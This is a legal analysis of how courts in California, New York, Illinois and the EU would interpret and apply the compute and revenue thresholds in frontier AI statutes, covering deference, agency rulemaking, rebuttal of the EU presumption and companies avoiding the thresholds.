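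The court rejected his argument, though it was respectable on the wording alone. The provision ordinarily required both houses to approve a treasurer, and the court rejected his reading because it would have let one house install a treasurer over the other's refusal. The court explained that a law's intent prevails over its letter, and that courts should read the letter to fit the law's spirit if possible.

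An attorney general would quote that passage in almost any dispute about SB 53, but "if possible" is an important limit. The words about refusal by "both" houses allowed the court's reading, whereas "greater than 10^26" cannot be read to include 9.9 × 10^25. The developer would quote the opinion too, because it repeats the usual rule that clear language needs no interpretation. The passage would help the attorney general most in disputes about words such as "used" and "computing for", where a California judge could openly ask which meaning serves the act.

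New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, puts more weight on the text. In *Majewski v. Broadalbin-Perth Central School District* (1998), a case about whether a change to workers' compensation law applied to pending lawsuits, it called the text the clearest sign of what legislators intended. When a text is unclear, New York judges also consult its purpose and background documents, which could include Governor Kathy Hochul's memorandum on the original RAISE bill. In the memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul complained of broad duties "without adequate specificity". A developer could cite that complaint against any reading that makes the amended thresholds less precise.

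She also said that the law created "a unified benchmark" with California, according to the press release reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. Her statement gives a New York judge a reason to follow California rulings on wording the two laws share, but it doesn't help interpret wording found only in New York's law, such as "group of persons acting in concert".

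In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court followed the text of a statute despite the potentially severe consequences. A restaurant employee sued under the state's biometric privacy law because she had to scan her fingerprint to use the company's computers. The court had to decide whether a violation occurred only at the first scan or at every scan. White Castle estimated that counting every scan could expose it to more than $17 billion in damages. By four votes to three, the court counted every scan, saying that clear language applies even if the consequences are "harsh, unjust, absurd or unwise". It suggested that the legislature look at the problem, and in 2024 the legislature changed the law to limit the damages.

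An Illinois judge who followed *Cothron* would readily apply the compute threshold to a harmless model at 1.1 × 10^26 operations and leave the rich laboratory with $20 million in revenue in the lower tier. The case also shows how readily a majority may find language clear, since the three dissenters thought the statute could reasonably be read the other way.

California's court is the most willing of the three to consider purpose, but SB 53's wording gives the least support for adding together the compute of sister companies X and Y. The New York and Illinois courts keep closer to the text, and the attorney general in each state can rely on a definition of "person" that probably covers the pair without any appeal to purpose.

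### How much weight official readings carry

Deference is the weight a court gives to an agency's reading of a statute. California's leading case on it is *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). Yamaha had bought musical instruments without paying sales tax, stored them in California, and given some away in other states as promotions. The tax board claimed that Yamaha owed tax on the gifts, relying on a short published summary of an opinion by the board's lawyers.

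The California Supreme Court held that the lower court had given the summary too much weight. When an agency makes a rule under power delegated by the legislature, a court asks only whether the rule is within that power and reasonably necessary to the statute's purpose. An agency's opinion about what a statute means doesn't have the same force, and its weight depends on whether the agency has relevant expertise, whether senior officials considered the question carefully, and whether the agency has been consistent.

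No one has been given the power to make rules about SB 53's thresholds, so any official reading of them is an opinion that a judge may reject. An interpretation that the attorney general first adopts in a lawsuit would deserve little deference. A careful opinion published before the dispute would deserve more, though the attorney general's office has no special knowledge of how companies train models. The Department of Technology may have that knowledge, but its role under the act is to advise on what the definitions should be, not to interpret the current ones.

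New York's rule comes from *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance Co.* (1980), which concerned a dollar limit. Under the state's car insurance law, an injured person could recover lost earnings of up to $1,000 a month, less 20%. The insurance superintendent, whose department later became part of the Department of Financial Services, had read the law as applying the cap first and then subtracting the 20%, so nobody could receive more than $800. The Court of Appeals subtracted the 20% from actual lost earnings before applying the cap, so a person who had lost $1,250 a month could receive the full $1,000.

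The court gave the superintendent's regulation little weight because the order of the two steps was purely a question of how to read the statute. It said an agency deserves more deference when a term depends on technical practice or on evaluating facts. DIGIT would have a fair claim to deference if it decided that repeating calculations to save memory is not part of the computing that "trained" a model. Its claim would be much weaker if it decided whether "together with its affiliates" includes affiliates sold last year, because a judge can read that phrase as well as a regulator.

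Illinois courts give substantial weight to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute it administers, but they decide legal questions for themselves. In *Hadley v. Illinois Department of Corrections* (2007), the state's supreme court struck down a prison rule on medical fees because the rule conflicted with a statutory exemption for indigent inmates.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ended the *Chevron* rule, under which federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Federal judges must now find the best reading themselves. They would apply *Loper Bright* to a compute threshold enacted by Congress, but the decision does not control how state courts read state statutes.

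It also leaves Congress free to give an agency power to define a term. Executive Order 14110 worked somewhat like that. It required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and it set a threshold of 10^26 operations until the Secretary acted. The three states copied the order's wording about operations, including the number, but not the power to update it. A federal statute written like the order would let an agency lower the number by regulation, and a court would decide only whether the agency had stayed within its power.

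### Whether DIGIT could lower or redefine a threshold

Section 1429 of New York's General Business Law is the best source of authority for a regulator who wants to extend the law's reach. Its first sentence authorizes DIGIT to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". Its second sentence allows DIGIT to "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would promote safety and transparency consistent with the article's "underlying purpose".

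If DIGIT adopted a rule treating any model trained with more than 5 × 10^25 operations as a frontier model, it would argue that the legislature wanted transparency about dangerous models and that better training methods had made such models possible below 10^26 operations.

The rule would almost certainly fail. A rule that contradicts a definition does not implement it. Under section 1425, the article "shall only apply to frontier models", so DIGIT has no authority over the models the rule would add. The phrase "underlying purpose" appears only in the sentence about extra reporting, where it limits what DIGIT may require. And from 2028 DIGIT must publish a yearly report that includes any "recommended updates to this article", which suggests that it cannot make those updates itself.

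A developer could also argue from *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). New York's Public Health Council used its power to deal with matters affecting public health to ban smoking in many indoor places, but exempted bars, conventions and restaurants with fewer than fifty seats. The Court of Appeals struck down the ban even though nobody doubted that smoking was harmful.

The court concluded for four reasons that the Council had made policy that belonged to the legislature. The Council's exemptions showed that it had balanced health against business interests. It had written a whole set of rules with almost no legislative guidance. Legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the subject. Writing the exemptions had required no special knowledge of health.

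A $500 million revenue line is closely comparable, because it also balances safety against the interests of smaller businesses. If DIGIT lowered it to $100 million, it would strike a new balance. DIGIT's position would be worse than the Council's in one respect, because New York's legislators did agree on a number. They chose it in March 2026 to replace the original act's spending tests, which Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes.

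New York courts let agencies set numerical limits in some circumstances. In *LeadingAge New York v. Shah* (2018), the Court of Appeals upheld a health department rule that limited the use of state money to pay executives more than $199,000 a year, because the rule served the department's task of seeing that state health money was well spent, which the legislature had given it. The court struck down a related limit that covered executive pay from private sources, because it was too far removed from that task. In 2014, the court had applied *Boreali* to strike down New York City's 16-ounce limit on sugary drinks.

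That distinction suggests DIGIT could choose figures the RAISE Act leaves open. For example, it might set an acceptable margin of error for compute estimates, much as the Supreme Court in *Utility Air* let an agency choose a minimum where the statute set none. The table applies these cases to several rules DIGIT might write. DIGIT has not proposed any of these rules, and the table's predictions are inferences.

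| Possible DIGIT rule | Would a New York court probably uphold it? |
|---|---|
| Developers may estimate compute by either of two standard methods, within a stated margin of error | Yes |
| Computing used to generate unpublished synthetic data counts | Probably |
| "Gross revenues" means the revenue in a company's audited accounts | Yes |
| Owning 25% of a developer is treated as control unless the owner proves otherwise | Uncertain |
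| Money raised from investors counts as revenue | No |
| The revenue line is $100 million | No |
| A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is a frontier model | No |
| Every frontier developer must send DIGIT more detail after a critical safety incident | Probably |

The ownership rule is uncertain because it would shift the burden of proving control, which the statute places on the state. A rule about evidence is closer to implementing the statute than a new revenue threshold would be, but a 25% owner often has no control over the company.

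DIGIT could be most useful in applying the last rule in the table. The second sentence of section 1429 doesn't limit extra reporting to large frontier developers, so DIGIT could require the laboratory with billions from investors and $20 million in revenue to report more about an accident. It might even try to make that laboratory publish summaries of its risk assessments.

The second step would be much riskier. The act requires those summaries from large frontier developers and a shorter report from other frontier developers. If DIGIT demanded the same summaries from both, a court could fairly conclude that DIGIT had abolished the revenue threshold without mentioning revenue. The rule might also be hard to enforce, because the attorney general's main penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

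### What SB 53's drafting history gives each side

California courts readily consult drafts and committee reports when a statute is unclear. If legislators removed a provision from a bill, the courts treat that as strong evidence that the enacted law doesn't contain it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared its main account of the changes for a hearing on September 11, 2025, before the final vote, so it is better evidence than the Senate report in the class-action cases, which appeared after the president had signed the law.

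A developer's strongest evidence is that the legislature removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition before it enacted SB 53. SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, would also have had a state agency update its definition of a covered model by regulation every year, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. The legislature had therefore twice considered letting officials change the definition, but the law it enacted leaves every update to legislators, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

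The amendments also removed foundation models below the compute threshold. The enacted law encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving such models but does not require it. Legislators had evidently thought about accidents with models below 10^26 operations and chose to keep reporting voluntary. That choice comes close to directly refuting an attorney general who wants to treat a dangerous model at 9.9 × 10^25 operations as a frontier model.

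Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to make the upper tier smaller, which is good evidence against reading "revenues" broadly. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had announced the July version as a measure for "the largest AI companies".

An attorney general can still find some support in this history. The committee's list of concessions does not cover which operations count toward the total or when one company controls another, so reading those terms broadly would not undo the bargain. The committee also described the bill as covering "the most powerful and expensive models", which supports counting the work that made a model powerful, such as generating synthetic data.

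#### The Department of Technology's recommendations

The California Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The department took public comments until June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. In August 2026, the State of California's list of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed nothing filed, and the department does not appear to have published anything since.

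The statute requires the department to consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and to align its recommendations with any definition adopted in a federal law or regulation, so far as that fits the act's purposes. A threshold enacted by Congress could therefore enter California law on the department's recommendation, but only if the state legislature voted for it.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies the policy should cover among the design choices California makes as it begins to implement SB 53. This fairly describes the department's advisory work, but it would be misleading as a description of anyone's legal power, because no official can add a company that the current definitions exclude.

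If legislators ignored three annual reports, the threshold could miss models as capable as those it first covered. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which generally approves of SB 53, says training efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations at the start of 2026 would need only about 2.1 × 10^25 three years later.

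A recommendation could also affect lawsuits before anyone acts on it. If the department advised adding synthetic data to the definition, a developer would argue that the current definition excludes it. The attorney general would answer that the department only wanted to clarify the existing meaning. A judge should probably give neither argument much weight, because the department's view in 2027 is poor evidence of what legislators meant in 2025. The department's explanation of how training works could be more useful.

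### Protective laws, penalties and fair notice

Courts also use general presumptions about how to read statutes, called canons. Under these canons, judges should read remedial laws, which protect people from harm, broadly enough to provide that protection, but should read penalties narrowly. The state AI laws protect the public and carry penalties, so lawyers can cite a canon for either a broad or a narrow reading.

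In California, the canon of reading protective laws broadly is probably stronger than the canon of reading penalties narrowly. In *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), the state attorney general sued faucet makers under Proposition 65, a law against putting toxic chemicals into sources of drinking water. The makers argued that a faucet was not a "source" and that courts should read a law with penalties narrowly. The California Supreme Court ruled for the attorney general, saying that the state's courts had generally applied the narrow rule to criminal statutes rather than to laws with only civil penalties.

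The phrase "source of drinking water" naturally covers a faucet, so the protective canon helped the court choose a meaning the phrase already had. A court could use the canon in the same way to interpret "computing for the original training run", but not to treat $20 million in revenue as exceeding a $500 million threshold.

The penalty canon should matter more in disputes about revenue than in disputes about compute, because the main penalties apply only above the revenue threshold. But a court can't read "trained using" broadly for developers below that threshold and narrowly for those above it. In *Clark v. Martinez* (2005), an immigration case, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected giving the same words in a statute different meanings for different people.

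The constitutional requirement of fair notice gives developers a stronger defense than the penalty canon. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against two broadcasters because the Federal Communications Commission had changed its policy after the broadcasts. A developer that relied on the standard formula for training compute could make a similar objection if the attorney general announced a broader way of counting compute for the first time in a complaint.

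A DIGIT rule published before training began would remove most of that objection, so DIGIT has good reason to write one soon. Without such a rule, a judge could adopt the wider count from then on and impose little or no penalty for earlier conduct. New York's act allows this because it sets only a maximum penalty and ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

### Exemptions and the burden of proof

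Courts long read exemptions from protective laws narrowly. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that practice for federal overtime law in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2018). The law exempts any "salesman, partsman, or mechanic" primarily engaged in selling or servicing cars, and the Court held, five to four, that this exemption covers dealership employees who advise customers about repairs. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that exemptions are as much a part of the law's purpose as the overtime requirement, so they deserve a fair reading rather than a narrow one.

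*Encino* does not bind state courts, and California's Supreme Court said in *Ramirez v. Yosemite Water Co.* (1999) that it reads exemptions from the state's overtime rules narrowly. An attorney general might cite *Ramirez* to argue that the revenue threshold is an exemption for small companies and should be read narrowly too. But the drafters put the threshold in a definition, and the reasoning in *Encino* would still be persuasive, especially alongside *Clackamas*.

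The debate matters more for New York's academic research exemption. Suppose an accredited university in the state trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for a research project, then licenses the model to a company that sells access. The exemption protects the university only "to the extent" that it is engaged in academic research. On a fair reading, the exemption would cover the training and the published experiments, but probably not the commercial license. The university would ordinarily have to prove that its work qualified.

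In *E.M.D. Sales v. Carrera* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an employer claiming an exemption from federal overtime law must show only that the exemption more likely than not applies, which is the ordinary standard in civil cases. Sales representatives for a food distributor had sued for overtime, and the company said they were exempt as outside salesmen. The lower courts had required the company to prove this by "clear and convincing" evidence. The workers argued that overtime pay was too important for the ordinary standard, but the Court pointed out that it uses that standard for other important rights, including protection against employment discrimination.

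California's Evidence Code has the same default, so an attorney general would probably have to meet the ordinary standard to prove that a developer crossed a threshold. The standard of proof could decide a case about compute. Suppose her expert estimates that a developer used 1.1 × 10^26 operations, with a 95% chance that the true figure is within 30% of that. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the developer exceeded 10^26 is about 73%. That would be enough under the ordinary standard, but probably not if the court required clear and convincing evidence. If the estimate were 1.02 × 10^26, the chance would be only about 55%. That would still favor the attorney general, but many judges would hesitate to impose a large penalty on evidence so close to even, and the outcome would probably depend on the developer's own training logs.

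## The European Union's threshold as a presumption

In California, the threshold is part of the definition, so a finding that a developer used 1.02 × 10^26 operations could decide a case. Under the EU AI Act, a total above 10^25 only creates a presumption about a model's capabilities, so lawyers will argue less about words such as "used" and more about what the model can do.

### From the number to the duties

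Under the first condition in Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of "the most advanced models". The condition contains no number, so read literally, it covers a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations that performs as well as the leading ones. The European Commission's guidelines confirm that a provider's duties begin as soon as its model meets the condition. The 10^25 figure is in the next paragraph of the article, and because of it the Commission does not have to test every large model before the duties apply.

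The provider of a model above 10^25 must notify the Commission, giving its compute estimate to two significant figures and explaining the method. It is less clear whether the provider of the 8 × 10^24 model must notify anyone. As worded, the European Commission's *Article 52* requires notice whenever a model "meets the condition" of having high-impact capabilities, however little compute it took. But under the guidelines, the only triggers for now are crossing 10^25 and making a large modification to a model that already has such capabilities. The Commission could hardly fine a provider for relying on its own guidelines, although they do not bind the Court of Justice.

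The table follows the Commission's account of who has to produce evidence and when the duties apply.

| Situation | Who has to produce the evidence | When the provider has the duties |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes 10^25 operations and the provider does not object | The provider, on compute only | From the moment the model meets the threshold |
| The provider objects and the Commission agrees | The provider | Until the Commission informs it of the decision |
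| The provider objects and the Commission disagrees | The provider | From the moment the model met the threshold |
| The provider should have notified but did not | The Commission | From the moment the model met the condition |
| The Commission designates the model under Annex XIII | The Commission | From the moment the Commission informs the provider |

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the laboratory with $20 million in revenue, the maximum would be €15 million, most of a year's revenue.

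### Rebutting the presumption

Suppose the company with the harmless model at 1.1 × 10^26 operations offers it in Europe. In California, the company is a frontier developer and has almost no argument otherwise. In Europe, it can send test results with its notification and argue that a model weaker than several free ones is not among the most advanced. The Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark scores and strongly advises providers to add evidence such as the number of parameters, the training methods and the tools the model will use. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, which makes the argument harder for this company because its model is at eleven times the threshold.

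The company has to carry out the duties while it waits for the Commission's decision. If the Commission plans to reject the argument, it must first send a draft decision, hear the company and let it see the file. If the Commission accepts the argument, the company must notify it again when the facts change substantially, for example after further training.

Article 52 also lets a provider argue that its model presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics", and the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats this as a separate argument from a lack of capability. The guidelines leave little room for it, since the Commission will not accept safety measures as a reason, on the grounds that a model that needs them still poses the risk. That seems right, because a provider could otherwise escape the duty to reduce risks by promising to reduce them. The Act defines systemic risk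 as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so a provider whose model has those capabilities seems to have no argument left.

The Commission treats "the most advanced models" as a standard that changes over time, so a model that was among the best in 2025 may be well behind by 2028. Article 52 lets the provider of a designated model ask for a reassessment after six months, but provides no such review for a model covered through the compute presumption. The provider of that model may present arguments "with its notification". A purposive judge might still allow a later request, since the reason for classifying the model would no longer apply.

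#### What the platform cases add

EU law already had a presumption much like this one. The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on the largest online platforms, imposes duties on "gatekeepers". The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets several numerical tests over a period of years. A company can meet them with a market value of €75 billion and a service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company may reply with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, it is not a gatekeeper, and Article 52 of the AI Act uses nearly the same words.

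In *ByteDance v Commission* (T-1077/23, 2024), ByteDance, which owns TikTok, met the numerical thresholds but argued that most of its value came from its business in China and that TikTok was a challenger to established networks. The General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled for the Commission and held that a company needs evidence making it highly plausible that the presumption is wrong. The court found that ByteDance's worldwide value was a sign of financial strength that it could use in Europe. It also found that TikTok had quickly grown to about half the size of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, and that young users spent more time on it than on other networks.

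Such rebuttals sometimes succeed. In 2023, the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser did not qualify as gateways even though they met the numerical thresholds.

An AI provider may have a good objection to the standard of proof. The Commission's guidelines require arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, a phrase taken from the Digital Markets Act. Under that Act, the Commission may immediately reject arguments that fail this test, and may open a longer market investigation before deciding on those that pass. The AI Act contains neither the word "manifestly" nor a second stage, so the Commission is using a test for getting a fuller hearing to decide the whole question. The word "exceptionally" in Article 52 of the AI Act gives the Commission some support, but a court could reasonably require only convincing evidence that the model is not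 among the most advanced.

*Zalando v Commission* (T-348/23, 2025) concerned how to count users, not how to rebut a presumption. The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Zalando sells clothes itself and also lets other sellers use its site, and only the second activity makes it a platform. It reported more than 83 million users in all but claimed that only about 31 million were users of the platform, based on the other sellers' share of sales. The General Court let the Commission count all the users because Zalando could not tell which of them had seen the other sellers' products.

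By the same reasoning, a provider that generates training data for three models on one cluster should keep separate records. If it can't say which operations were for which model, the Commission might attribute all of them to each. Both rulings came from the lower court. ByteDance appealed and Zalando said it would, so the final decision on these points belongs to the Court of Justice.

The number is often undisputed. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on August 31, 2026, after OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly users for its search function. The Commission's novel step was to classify a chatbot that can search the web as a search engine.

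### Designating a model below the number

The Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for deciding whether the model matches the most advanced models in capabilities or impact: the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered users. Low compute therefore counts against designation but does not rule it out.

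In the copy published by Mishcon de Reya, the criterion on test results extends to the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to". It could cover a model that does much better when it reasons for a long time or uses other software, even though the operations used to produce its answers don't count toward the 10^25 threshold.

Under Annex XIII, the Commission also presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A cheap model of modest ability could meet this threshold if 12,000 European companies had built it into their accounting software. The Commission could apparently designate such a model, because Article 51 refers to capabilities "or an impact", and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* gives significant impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. The provider would answer that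 systemic risk is by definition specific to high-impact capabilities, which an accounting model lacks. That argument is reasonable, so the Commission would be wise to choose a more dangerous model for its first case about reach.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that systemic risk is less a concrete threshold than a stand-in for uncertainty about these models. The criticism fits Annex XIII, which does not weight its seven criteria, so designation is hard to predict. Lack of notice is much less of a concern, because the duties that follow such a designation start only when the Commission informs the provider. The provider can then sue in the General Court, but EU judges tend to overturn complex technical assessments only for a manifest error, so the provider's best chance is to persuade the Commission before it designates the model.

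A regulator also has to know that the model exists and what it can do. Providers of general-purpose models must document their computational resources for the AI Office, even for models far below 10^25 operations, though providers that release their models under a free and open-source license may be exempt. No American state imposes a similar duty on developers below its compute threshold.

The AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules on these models since August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set concerned safety and went to developers reportedly including some of the most advanced. If a provider's answers are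 inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* explains that the office still prefers to begin with technical discussions.

### Whether 10^25 is out of date

The threshold dates from 2023, when few models were near it. By July 2025, France and Germany were pushing the Commission to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the legal news service MLex. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who often warns about its risks, also supported a revision. That November, the technology lobby group CCIA complained to Euronews (2025) that the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments, had missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold".

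Critics who call the 10^25 threshold outdated can mean that it is too low or that it is too high. It is too low if the law is aimed at the models nearest the frontier, since Epoch AI's list already had 33 models at or above it in mid-2025, and they cannot all have been among the most advanced. The threshold may be too high if the law is aimed at models able to do a certain amount of harm, because training methods have improved. At the rate of improvement that Reason Foundation cites, a model trained with 10^25 operations in late 2026 would perform about as well as one trained with nearly 5 × 10^25 three years earlier.

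Article 51 mentions both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to change the threshold, and they seem to point in opposite directions. Better algorithms make a model of a given size more capable, which favors a lower threshold, while better hardware lets more companies reach the threshold, which favors a higher one. The definition of high-impact capabilities settles the question in favor of raising it, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. An outdated threshold would also conflict with the word "exceptionally", because good rebuttals would be common. If a hundred models are above 10^25 and only ten are among the most advanced, the providers of the other ninety would have a good rebuttal.

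If the threshold had been ten times higher, only two models on the mid-2025 list would have had estimated compute above it, at 10^26. The Commission could still have covered any of the others, but it would have had to assess them one at a time and defend each decision. Anyone who thinks the AI Office has too few staff for that has a reason to keep the lower threshold, even if it covers some unremarkable models.

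The Commission can change the number by a delegated act, a measure that amends details of a law under a power granted by legislators. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. New York's DIGIT has no comparable power. In an earlier question-and-answer page, the Commission raised the possibility of adjusting the number, adding thresholds, or both.

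Article 51 provides that the Commission "shall" adopt such acts "when necessary". A government could try to sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden won such a case in 2015 over chemicals that disrupt hormones, but there the legislature had set the Commission a deadline. "When necessary" leaves the Commission much more freedom, and a court would probably intervene only if the threshold had become plainly indefensible.

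By the end of 2026, the Commission's position was that the threshold might need to change, but it had not committed to changing it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) relays an MLex report on an internal note that made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although MLex expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Legislators adopted the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) in July, and the text of Article 51 that the European Commission published afterwards still sets the threshold at 10^25. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold by early December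 2026.

### How the Court of Justice reads a threshold

The Court of Justice considers a provision's wording, its context and the law's objectives together, and often its drafting history too. It considers the objectives even when the wording is unambiguous, which an American textualist usually wouldn't do. But the Court won't use an objective to override clear and precise wording. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-582/08, 2010), the Commission claimed that legislators had mistakenly left a cross-reference out of a directive on tax refunds. The Court refused to read the missing words in, citing legal certainty. Judge Easterbrook had taken much the same view of the class-action deadline.

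The most important case on thresholds is *Illumina and Grail v Commission* (2024). Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, agreed in 2020 to pay more than $7 billion for Grail, which was developing a blood test for cancer. Grail had no revenue in Europe, so the deal fell below the EU and national revenue thresholds for merger review. The Commission feared that Illumina would cut off Grail's rivals, so it invited national authorities to refer the deal under Article 22 of the Merger Regulation, which lets member states refer "any concentration" (a merger or takeover) that affects trade between them and threatens competition. France did, and several other countries joined.

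The General Court upheld this in 2022, and the words "any concentration" seem broad enough to allow it. The Court of Justice reversed. It found that legislators had written Article 22 mainly to help countries that had no merger control of their own, notably the Netherlands at the time, and to spare companies from having several authorities review the same deal. Neither purpose required letting a country refer a deal that it could not review under its own law.

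The Commission had argued that its reading served the regulation's aim, because a company with little revenue can still matter a great deal to competition. The Court replied that thresholds also serve an aim, which is to let companies find out easily whether they need approval, and from whom. It added that legislators can change the thresholds or add a safeguard if they miss harmful deals. The judgment was given on final appeal, and the Commission withdrew its other decisions in the case, including a €432 million fine on Illumina for completing the deal without waiting for approval.

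*Illumina* is strong authority against treating 9 × 10^24 operations as if they were more than 10^25, but much weaker authority against designation, because Article 51 already contains the kind of safeguard that the Court said legislators could add. Some countries have since added one for mergers by letting their authorities call in deals below the usual thresholds. Italy used such a power in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai. The judgment would still matter if the Commission extended the designation power to models with neither frontier capabilities nor wide reach.

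#### Companies and projects divided into parts

The Court has been more willing to look past formal separation when it interprets the wording that accompanies a numerical threshold. *HaTeFo* (C-110/13, 2014) concerned a German manufacturer that claimed a higher investment subsidy for small and medium-sized companies. The EU definition of these companies sets limits on staff and finances, and a company must add the figures of "linked" enterprises to its own. HaTeFo and another company were connected through members of one family, but neither company controlled the other in any of the ways the definition listed. The definition also covered links through a group of people "acting jointly".

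In HaTeFo, the Court held that the two companies could count as linked if, in economic reality, they formed a single unit through people who worked together to influence both. This did not require a contract between those people or proof that they meant to get around the definition. The national court had to apply the test to the facts. The definition's purpose was to reserve help for companies that really had the disadvantages of being small. If HaTeFo applied in New York, it would be a useful precedent for reading "group of persons acting in concert", because it makes proof of motive unnecessary.

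The Court took a similar approach to projects in *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96, 1999). An EU directive required member states to assess projects likely to have significant effects on the environment, and let them set thresholds for certain types of project. Ireland required an assessment for new forests above 200 hectares and for peat extraction above 50 hectares. It took no account of a project's location, or of several smaller projects side by side. Ireland did not deny that no peat project had ever been assessed, although mechanized digging was destroying valuable bogs.

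The Court ruled that Ireland had exceeded its discretion and that developers must not be able to defeat the directive by splitting projects. Ireland's size limits failed because they were subordinate to a wider duty to assess significant effects. Nobody asked the Court to disregard a number that the EU legislature itself had chosen. Article 51 has elements of both situations, because the legislature chose its number but the number serves a wider test of capability.

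### Abuse of law

EU courts also apply a general principle against abuse of law, under which nobody may claim an advantage by meeting a rule's conditions artificially. In *Emsland-Stärke* (C-110/99, 2000), a German company received subsidies for exporting potato starch to Switzerland, but trucks drove the starch straight back soon after it cleared Swiss customs. The company had met the formal conditions for the subsidy, and the Court of Justice set out a two-part test for abuse. Objective circumstances must show that the rule's purpose was not achieved despite formal compliance, and the company must have intended to gain the advantage by creating the conditions for it artificially.

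*Halifax* (C-255/02, 2006) applied the principle to value-added tax. A British bank wanted to build call centers but could recover less than 5% of the tax on the construction, because most banking services are exempt. It routed the work through subsidiaries so that the group could recover all of the tax. The Court held that an arrangement is abusive if it produces a tax advantage contrary to the purpose of the rules and objective evidence shows that the advantage was its essential aim. Businesses may still choose the structure that minimizes their tax, and an arrangement with a real explanation other than the tax advantage is not abusive.

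A court that finds abuse treats the arrangement as if the abusive steps had not been taken, so the company repays what it gained. The court can't impose a penalty based only on that finding, because *Halifax* requires a clear and unambiguous legal basis for one.

The principle of abuse of rights is not limited to tax and subsidies, but it fits a compute threshold poorly. The exporters in *Emsland-Stärke* gave up nothing, because their starch returned to the Community, whereas a developer that stops training early to stay below the threshold ends up with a different model.

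### A model that stops at 9 × 10^24 operations

Suppose a laboratory plans a model that needs 2 × 10^25 operations. Its lawyers advise it to stop at 9 × 10^24 to avoid the European duties, and its staff record the reason in internal messages. The Commission would check the count first. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, and the laboratory may have left out unpublished synthetic data. If the messages also refer to finishing the training after release, the laboratory already knows that the model will cross the threshold, so it must notify the Commission.

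If the count is right and the laboratory has stopped, the presumption does not apply. Given *Illumina*, the Court of Justice would not lower the number to catch the laboratory. Abuse of law would not help the Commission either, because although the messages prove the motive, the laboratory did not create anything artificially. The remedy would make no sense anyway, because a court would have to treat the laboratory as the provider of a 2 × 10^25 model that nobody trained.

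Sister companies could not avoid the threshold by splitting a model's training between them. Article 51 counts the compute used for "its training", meaning the model's, regardless of how much each company used. If companies X and Y each contribute 6 × 10^24 operations to the same model, the total is 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission would not need *HaTeFo* or *Commission v Ireland* to add the two stages together.

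The outcome for the laboratory that stopped early then depends on how capable its model is. Epoch estimates that training Grok-3, a model from early 2025, took about fifty times as many operations as the laboratory's 9 × 10^24. A model trained with so little compute will usually be well behind the leaders by late 2026. Whatever its motive for stopping, the laboratory will have avoided duties that legislators meant for more capable models.

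Distillation or long reasoning at the time of use might still make the model as capable as the best models. It would then meet the first condition of Article 51 without any presumption, and the Commission could designate it. The Commission would have to prove the model's capabilities, but public test scores would be strong evidence, as would any internal message predicting that the smaller run would match the frontier. Annex XIII does not list motive as a criterion, so the messages about avoidance would mainly be evidence of what the laboratory expected the model to do.

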